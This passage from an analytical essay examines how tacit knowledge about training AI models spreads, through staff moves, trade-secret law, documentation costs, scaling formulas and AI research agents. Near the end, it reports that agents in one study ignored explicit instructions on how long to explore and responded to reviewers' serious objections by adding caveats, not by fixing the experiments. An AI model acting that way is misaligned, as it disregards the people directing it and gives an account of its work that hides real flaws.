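Here $n$ is the number of firms, $w_{ji}$ is the number of AI workers who move from firm $j$ to firm $i$ in a year, and $s_j$ is the total number who leave firm $j$. For example, if a firm with a score of 0.02 loses 100 AI workers and 10 of them join firm $i$, they add 0.0017 to firm $i$'s score.

AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of firms took 73% of the AI workers who changed firms in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. For other workers, the share stayed near 83%. Firms that had hired many AI workers also tended to attract more of them. In the fitted model for the United States, a firm with twice as many past AI hires as another would attract about 2.06 times as many new ones, slightly more than the 1.95 times for other workers. The leading American firms also changed often. About 27% of the most central tenth dropped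 out of that group each year, compared with about 10% in the network for other workers.

Li and colleagues also found that a firm's position was related to its market value. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's score went with a 2.3% higher value the following year, after controlling for its assets and its numbers of AI workers and other staff. They also paired each of 136 firms whose rank had jumped sharply with a similar firm whose rank had not. After the jump, the value of the firms that rose in rank increased by about 10% relative to their pairs.

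The recruits' knowledge may not have caused these increases. A firm with improving prospects attracts both skilled workers and investors, and the study acknowledges that its comparison can't rule out this explanation. The firms that jumped also hired more AI workers overall and increased their revenue. A famous recruit could also raise a company's value by impressing investors, without telling his new colleagues anything. The same regression links a larger AI workforce to a slightly lower value when the other factors are held constant. Few people would conclude from this that AI staff make companies less valuable, so we should be just as careful about the positive figure.

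The study also provides little evidence about frontier training in particular. It includes only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. It identifies AI jobs by searching for 213 terms that cover robotics and hardware as well as language models, and the ten most central American firms include Walmart and General Motors. It does not measure whether recruits taught anyone anything.

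Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, come closer to isolating a cause. Using similar records for American listed firms, they estimated how a firm's output depends on its capital, its staff and the AI investments of the companies it hires AI workers from. Because better firms may simply hire from better places, they also used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a competitor for a time. Strict enforcement in the states a firm recruits from makes workers there harder to hire, but should have little direct effect on the firm's own productivity. This analysis also found that hiring from companies with more AI raised productivity, but its estimates were larger than those from the ordinary regressions, and the paper relies only on their direction.

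The gains came mainly from hiring people who had worked at companies with few layers of management, while hiring from other companies brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues think this is because people in flatter companies do a wider range of work and so learn more that is useful elsewhere. This makes sense and fits the example of the 20 engineers, where someone who understands the whole system is worth several people who each understand one part. But they measured range crudely, by counting the job titles in a person's profile that were separated by symbols such as commas and slashes, so "engineer/researcher" would count as two roles.

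### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Evidence from three AI companies is more direct but less systematic. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered leading researchers, many of them at rival laboratories, packages worth $200 million to $500 million. In October it laid off more than 600 people from its AI division, according to press reports that Wang and colleagues cite. Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised group under Alexandr Wang.

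The new group released its model less than a year after the hiring peaked, so it could clearly finish one quickly. The recruits' contribution is much harder to determine. Meta already had enormous computing power and engineers who had trained several generations of Llama models, and it could read everything DeepSeek and others had published in the meantime. Companies also tend to hire heavily after a disappointment, and the next model might have been better anyway. To measure what the recruits added, we would need to know what Meta's existing staff would have built with the same money.

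Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a founding team of about a dozen, many of whom had worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Google. The company released its first chatbot, Grok, that November, and later built one of the world's largest computing clusters. We would expect a laboratory that starts with experienced people to reach the frontier quickly if training skill is tacit and moves with the people who have it, but also if skill matters little and anyone with enough processors can train a strong model.

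The efficiency of xAI's models might help to separate these explanations, because skilled engineers should need less compute for the same result. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. If so, much of their performance seems to have come from the amount of compute used. But xAI's engineers may have known how to train more efficiently and chosen to use more compute to finish sooner.

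DeepSeek is good evidence that a company can reach the frontier without hiring mainly from American laboratories. In 2025, the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had some experience in the United States.

The author count doesn't show that foreign experience was unimportant, because it gives everyone equal weight, although a handful of people may make most of the difficult decisions. Samsung, for example, began with one experienced adviser and four engineers whom he helped to recruit. The count also measures relevant experience imperfectly. Someone with a doctorate from an American university may have learned nothing there about large training runs, while someone who learned the trade at an American company's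 laboratory in Beijing might still count as home-grown.

DeepSeek's staff could also learn from foreign papers and open models, and they had already trained several models of their own. Epoch AI credits them with original methods, including GRPO and a more efficient form of attention, and suggests that a shortage of computing power may push laboratories to find ways to use less of it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude, but a company can't get practice from distillation. DeepSeek's engineers seem to have acquired most of their skill by doing the work themselves, and other well-funded newcomers could do the same with enough time.

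### Who gains when staff move in both directions

Researchers who leave a leading laboratory may help its rivals, but the leader also hires from those rivals. Epoch AI notes that people have moved in both directions between OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, which has much less compute. It therefore doubts that staff movement does much to help laboratories with a tenth of the leader's compute.

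However, even an equal exchange of staff can narrow the gap in knowledge. Suppose the leader knows ten useful things that the follower doesn't, and the follower knows four that the leader doesn't. If each learns half of what it lacks, the leader's advantage falls from six to three, because the follower learns five things and the leader learns two.

In practice the exchange is probably not equal. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, and a junior researcher at DeepSeek $100,000 to $200,000. After adjusting for China's lower cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. If better pay lets the leader hire more of its rivals' best people than it loses, staff movement could widen its lead. Nobody has counted these moves well enough to say which laboratories gain more from them, and a count would also have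 to consider what each person knew.

When researchers move, they also set back the laboratories as a group. Axios points out that research depends on trust and long-lasting teams, and that frequent departures interrupt projects. A recruit's old employer can therefore lose more than her new employer gains. If she understood how her former colleagues' work fitted together, that knowledge may be useless elsewhere.

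### What an employee may legally take

In the United States, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. An employee who leaves may not take or use her employer's trade secrets, but she keeps her general skill and experience. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can't stop her from taking a new job merely because of what she knows.

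This roughly matches the division between explicit and tacit knowledge. The company owns its file of hyperparameters, while the engineer keeps her ability to tell a harmless loss spike from a dangerous one. The match isn't exact, because a secret doesn't have to be written down. A learning rate she has memorised may still belong to the company. Her knowledge of what failed can also be a trade secret, because it would save a competitor money. But she can hardly forget that an experiment failed, and if she quietly steers her new team away from repeating it, her old employer will probably never find out. Even if it did, it would struggle to prove that she had used a secret rather than good judgement.

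Companies are in a stronger position when they can point to files or to questions that a rival asked. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, but Apple's lawsuit against the company covers more than hiring. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. If that is true, OpenAI could have learned something even from candidates who never joined. xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets.

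A non-compete agreement avoids the problem of proof, because the old employer only has to show where the researcher now works. It stops her from using her general skill, as well as any secrets, at a competitor. But California, where many of the leading laboratories are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that this ban made people in the state's information-technology industry change jobs more often and helped Silicon Valley develop. Elsewhere, such agreements may do less than employers hope. One study that Wang and colleagues cite found that executives who had signed one were only about 1.8% less likely to leave in a given year.

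### Restricting publication or restricting movement

A government or company that wants to slow the spread of training methods could limit what laboratories publish or where their staff can work next. The two measures would affect different kinds of knowledge.

| What the rival would gain | If laboratories publish less | If staff can't join rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and settings | Readers lose access, but recruits and gossip can still pass them on | A delay of a year may be enough to make them out of date |
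| Habits and judgement | Little changes, because papers convey little of this | The rival has to build them up through its own practice |
| Knowledge of what failed | Little changes, because laboratories rarely publish it | The rival repeats some of the failures |
| Confidence that a result is possible | The rival gets it anyway once the product is on sale | The same |
| Contacts | No direct effect | People can still talk without changing jobs |

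Limits on publication would most hinder those who are already skilled, such as an established rival that lacks only the method. They would hinder a newcomer less, because it couldn't have carried out much of the recipe anyway. Limits on researchers' movement would hinder the newcomer more, but they would do little to stop a company like DeepSeek if most of its staff learned their skills in China.

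Publishing less has drawbacks for the laboratories themselves. Epoch AI points out that the big companies still follow the academic literature and can copy open developers as easily as open developers can copy them. If everyone stopped publishing, the leaders would protect their own ideas but lose access to other people's. Outside researchers would also find it harder to check a developer's claims or to discover that a published result rests on a mistake, as Porian and colleagues did with the scaling laws.

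Employees would bear much of the burden of restrictions on movement, because they could no longer leave a bad employer or use a rival's offer to negotiate better pay. The restrictions would also be hard to maintain. When Hyundai tried to hire two of Samsung's most important engineers, Samsung's chairman went to the President of South Korea, who had both sent back. But Song and colleagues add that more junior engineers, who had worked on Samsung's most advanced technology, still moved to Hyundai and LG and spread it through the industry.

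If the United States made it harder for Chinese AI researchers to stay, in order to protect its laboratories' methods, the restriction could instead spread those methods, because some researchers would go home and take their experience with them. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI. Samsung found its first experienced engineers among Koreans who had studied in the United States and stayed to work because there were few suitable jobs at home.

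## Can tacit knowledge about training be written down or automated?

A laboratory that can't hire experienced engineers may eventually manage without them, because difficult techniques often become routine. Collins described four ways this happens, and model training has examples of each.

People who work together may notice that a detail matters and begin to mention it. Marin started skipping bad training steps after Soldaini suggested it, and has since published a write-up of this. Researchers may also find out why something works. Engineers used to rely on guesswork to deal with loss spikes, but they can now explain some of them by how the optimizer averages past gradients.

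A skill can also become common without anyone putting it into words, as cycling did. If most engineers can tell a healthy loss curve from a worrying one, a new colleague will learn to do so from them, and no company gains an advantage from it. Finally, someone may package a procedure so that people can use it without any skill. Engineers whose software includes the correction from Yao and colleagues can avoid a collapse without having heard of it.

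These routes help different people. A written explanation helps any competent reader. A skill that spreads through personal contact helps only those who already work in the field, so a newcomer in a country with no large laboratories might still lack it. A software package helps everyone until it fails on a model its makers never tried. Its users then need the understanding they had previously been able to do without.

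### What it costs to write things down

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that people could write down most of the knowledge they call tacit, but don't because writing it down would cost more than it returned.

Suppose an engineer's note will help $n$ people before it goes out of date, and will save each of them an amount $s$. It is worth writing if

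$$ns > c + r,$$

where $c$ is the cost of writing and updating the note and $r$ is the expected loss from its leaking to a rival.

For example, explaining how to diagnose a slow data program might take three days, cost the company $6,000 and save each reader $1,000. If only four people will need the explanation, the company loses money on it even if it never leaks. Frontier laboratories replace their methods quickly and worry about leaks, and few of their staff run the largest training jobs, so we expect them to leave a lot unwritten even if they could put all of it into words. Hugging Face, which had a large audience and little to lose from a leak, described its mistakes at length.

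The usual reply is that some judgement depends on belonging to a working community, which is close to what Collins means by collective tacit knowledge. For example, engineers at one laboratory may agree on whether a half-point gain on a noisy test is worth following up because they have argued about hundreds of such gains and seen which ones lasted. They could write down their current view, but tests and models change, and the group keeps revising its view through further arguments. The judgement of a reader who had only the document would gradually diverge from the group's.

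Both sides can be right about different things. The effort of writing things down explains well why reports leave out processor bugs and the handling of overlong answers, but it explains less well why a team with excellent documents still wants newcomers to sit with experienced staff.

AI systems may make it clearer how much tacit knowledge can be written down, because they make writing much easier and give each document many more readers. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how Yahoo turned its engineers' knowledge of its systems into 87 "skills", which are packages of instructions for AI agents. In a survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. These are the engineers' own estimates, and Bakal works at Yahoo.

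More text doesn't always help an agent, however, so someone still has to decide what the agent needs to know. Bakal cites one study in which files of background instructions cut agents' running time by 28%, and another in which such files made agents succeed less often and raised costs by over 20%.

### Intel's identical factories

A company can sometimes copy a whole process instead of writing down which parts matter. In the 1980s, whenever the chipmaker Intel moved a new technology into production, the share of working chips dropped and then slowly recovered. Staff called this pattern the "Intel U" after the shape of the graph.

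McDonald's *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* reports that, for one generation of chips, engineers checked that each step of the process hit a target value or stayed within set limits. But a specification covers only what somebody has thought to measure. Two factories could both meet it and still differ in a way nobody knew was important, just as two teams can follow the same training recipe and get different models.

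Intel's solution, Copy Exactly, was to make its factories identical. In a talk from STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, the executive who imposed the policy recalled that staff asked to vote on it, and he told the 21 of them that he had 22 votes. The factories ended up with the same equipment, recipe and air conditioning, and even the same paint and floor tiles. The paint presumably made no difference to the chips, but copying everything meant that Intel didn't have to work out which details mattered.

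A factory copied exactly from another inherits good practices that nobody has recognised. The Fogbank engineers might have kept their essential impurity if they had copied the old plant down to its cleaning methods. In an interview, Craig Barrett, then Intel's chairman, says Copy Exactly played an essential part in the company's recovery. It also gave Intel a backup source for its chips that he considered better than any outside supplier. But he is describing his own company's success, and Intel was also improving its manufacturing in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery came from copying.

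The executive said the policy drove many employees "nuts" because they wanted to adjust their own factory's settings. Banning all variation also prevents people from learning which details matter and gives every factory the same faults.

A laboratory could use Intel's method to open a second computing cluster, with the same processors, software versions and division of each layer across machines. But Intel could copy a process only after it worked at one site, and a laboratory training its next model has no working version to copy.

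### Turning a judgement into a curve

Engineers training a different model need to know which choices will still work at a larger scale. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to replace part of this judgement with a formula. Their experiments, many of them run by researchers at Meta, took more than 400,000 processor-hours.

The difficulty is that the method with the best results in a short trial may not be the best in a long run. Khatri and colleagues dealt with this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the early part of each run:

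$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R(C)$ is the share of answers the model gets right after training with computation $C$, and $R_0$ is its starting score. $A$ is the ceiling, the score it would approach with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation it needs to make half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the score rises.

Two hypothetical methods both start at 0.2, with $B$ equal to 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 0.5 and makes half its gain in 1,000 processor-hours. The slow method has a ceiling of 0.6 but takes 4,000 processor-hours to make half its gain.

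| Processor-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

An engineer who stopped both trials at 2,000 hours would choose the wrong method. A very experienced engineer might distrust the early lead but have trouble explaining why. Someone who fitted the curve could see that the fast method was already levelling off.

In the main experiments, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and had the model answer each of them 16 times after every 100 training steps. When fitting a curve to the scores, they left out roughly the first 1,500 processor-hours because the fit was more stable without them. For the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely.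 From three independent runs, they estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 for the curve's ceiling.

The experiments also measured the effects of details that engineers might otherwise argue about. In one comparison, using a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three ways of scaling the rewards gave similar results. Larger batches looked worse early on but reached a higher ceiling. Some details mattered only in combination with others. Removing the more precise format from the team's finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but a larger model did worse without it.

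This is real progress in turning craft into routine, but the formula works only for runs that stay stable, and it predicts scores on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. With small batches, those scores kept rising after results on outside benchmarks stopped improving, and an engineer who watched only the fitted curve would have missed this. Khatri and colleagues worked mostly on mathematics, with some programming, and left training on long, multi-step tasks to future research.

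The ceiling may also be harder to estimate than these results suggest. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), scores usually level off only at a late stage that most training budgets never reach. The paper compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law,

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of computation. This law has no ceiling at all, yet both fitted the data almost perfectly. A good fit therefore can't show where the ceiling is, which is what an engineer choosing between methods most needs to know. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation for mathematics but varied more for programming and planning.

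The study also supports the argument about costs. Replacing one kind of judgement took hundreds of thousands of processor-hours, which few teams would spend to avoid a few mistakes. But once someone has run the experiments and published the results, everyone else can use them just by reading the paper.

### Rules that experts forget to mention

Khatri and colleagues studied choices that engineers already knew they were making. Language models might be able to find rules that experts follow without stating them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in mathematics tutoring.

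An earlier project interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues took 320 short conversations from the same project, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to extract the experts' way of thinking from these conversations.

They then gave people who had never tutored mathematics either no guide or one of several guides, and asked each person to respond to five mistakes. The analysis covered 456 participants. On a ten-point scale, people with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, those with the guide from the interviews scored 0.43 below, and those with the model's guide scored about the same as the experts.

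Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell, but the rules suggest a simpler explanation. The first step in the model's guide was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies written with it opened with something like "Good try". The experts' guide listed encouragement as one option among many. This is probably another case of mismatched salience, in which experts can say "be encouraging" but didn't realise that beginners needed to hear it.

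The benefit was also narrower than the total score suggests. People with the model's guide wrote more caring replies than people with the experts' guide, but the replies did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in usefulness. A language model scored the replies, and its usefulness ratings agreed only moderately with those of experienced tutors. In a separate test where GPT-4o wrote the replies, general teaching tips from two university and college websites did about as well overall as the extracted rules, although the extracted rules led to more useful replies. When the team repeated this test with a weaker model, the extracted rules didn't help.

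To do the same for training, a laboratory would need hundreds of recorded decisions, each with what the engineer saw, what she chose and how it turned out. It could collect these from small trials, but few teams have completed ten very large runs. A tutoring conversation also contains most of what the tutor knew about the pupil, whereas a training log leaves out the ideas an engineer rejected in a few seconds.

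### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI agents can produce some of these records by doing the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. These figures are the company's own, and they measure code output more than judgement, since an engineer with excellent judgement can let an agent write every line.

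Another example is closer to the skills that training logs leave out. A routine upgrade once crashed tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days. It tested one setting at a time, much as Hugging Face's engineers had when their run slowed down.

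Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64% for the best in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these figures don't show that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's. The improvement over five months is more informative, although it also depends on Claude as the judge.

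In one safety project, Claude agents designed every experiment in a search for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Predicting which small-scale results will hold at full size is one of the skills experienced engineers are supposed to have.

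OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. Its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by its human researchers, but agents' working hours are easy to increase and don't measure what the company learned.

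OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny share of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided which results to pursue. An AI system again judged which tasks had succeeded. An intervention could mean anything from supplying a missing password to rescuing a bad experiment, so the intervention rate doesn't measure how much expert judgement the agents lacked.

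The agents are also changing how people learn from each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee described each small request that now goes to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration". A junior engineer who asks an agent about a crashed run instead of an older colleague gets an answer sooner, but she may never hear about the similar crash he saw three years ago. Agents could make training easier while reducing the number of people who understand it.

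### Agents with the knowledge but not the judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished research papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and processors for experiments. Researchers outside the AI companies who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

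The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one software bug, and they also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The engineering went much better than expected, since nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

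The reviewers clearly rejected the research, giving the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like those in the original papers, but dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the reviewers listed the most serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The agents resemble Ryle's chess player, who knows all the maxims but can't tell which one applies. More written advice might not have helped, since the agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore.

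The study covers only two questions and five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat with another company's model and software gave similar results, which makes a fault in the original set-up less likely. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Anthropic's optimism and the two rejections are compatible if agents are good at reaching a fixed target and bad at deciding what would answer an open question. The disagreement is about which of these abilities matters more at the frontier. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents now do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, AI systems could take over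 much of the tacit skill in training before they become good researchers.

### Who gets the agents' skill

A trained agent's skill can be copied without being written down. It is stored in billions of parameters that no one can read as instructions, but that a company can copy like any other file. Until now, a rival who wanted an engineer's unwritten skill had to hire her or learn from her.

AI agents could spread the skill widely. A small company that buys access to a good agent can have it diagnose a crashed run without employing anyone who has seen such a crash. The agent also leaves a record of its commands, results and stated reasons, including its failed attempts, which human engineers rarely write down. Kirgis and colleagues released such records from their experiments. A laboratory could search thousands of such records for habits that nobody had recognised, as Cho and colleagues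 did with the tutors.

But the agents and their records could also widen the closed laboratories' lead. A company can use its newest agent internally before selling it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Inside the company, the agent can read private code, test results and notes on failed runs. The company keeps the records of this work and can train its next agent on them. Outside customers get only the released version, with none of those documents.

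Cost is also a factor. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers for the same work.

Staff may resist having their skills recorded. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 61 professionals in marketing, sales, human resources and management to complete a simulated work task, then asked whether their organisation could reuse what they had produced. Participants were less willing to allow reuse by AI systems than by other people. Those who agreed to AI use shared their conversations less often than their finished work or written reasoning. Engineers at AI companies may feel differently, and an employer that records everything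 may not ask for consent. But if engineers withhold their conversations, the records will miss some of the informal advice that reports also leave out.

Written records are also easier to steal than skills spread across a team. In the earlier example, a rival that hired five of the 20 engineers would still lack expertise in about half of the system. If agents had recorded how every part worked, one leak could give the rival all of that knowledge. A company therefore has to weigh the benefit of keeping detailed records for its agents against the risk of theft.

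Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of skill. Companies will have difficulty keeping ordinary debugging skill to themselves, because customers pay for agents that can debug, and if one company refuses to sell them, its rivals will. If open-weight agents trail closed ones by about four months at this work, as open-weight models recently have on general tests, anyone with enough processors will soon be able to run a debugging agent without permission. A company can more easily keep what it learned from failures on its largest runs, since it can leave those records out of the data it uses to train the agents it sells.
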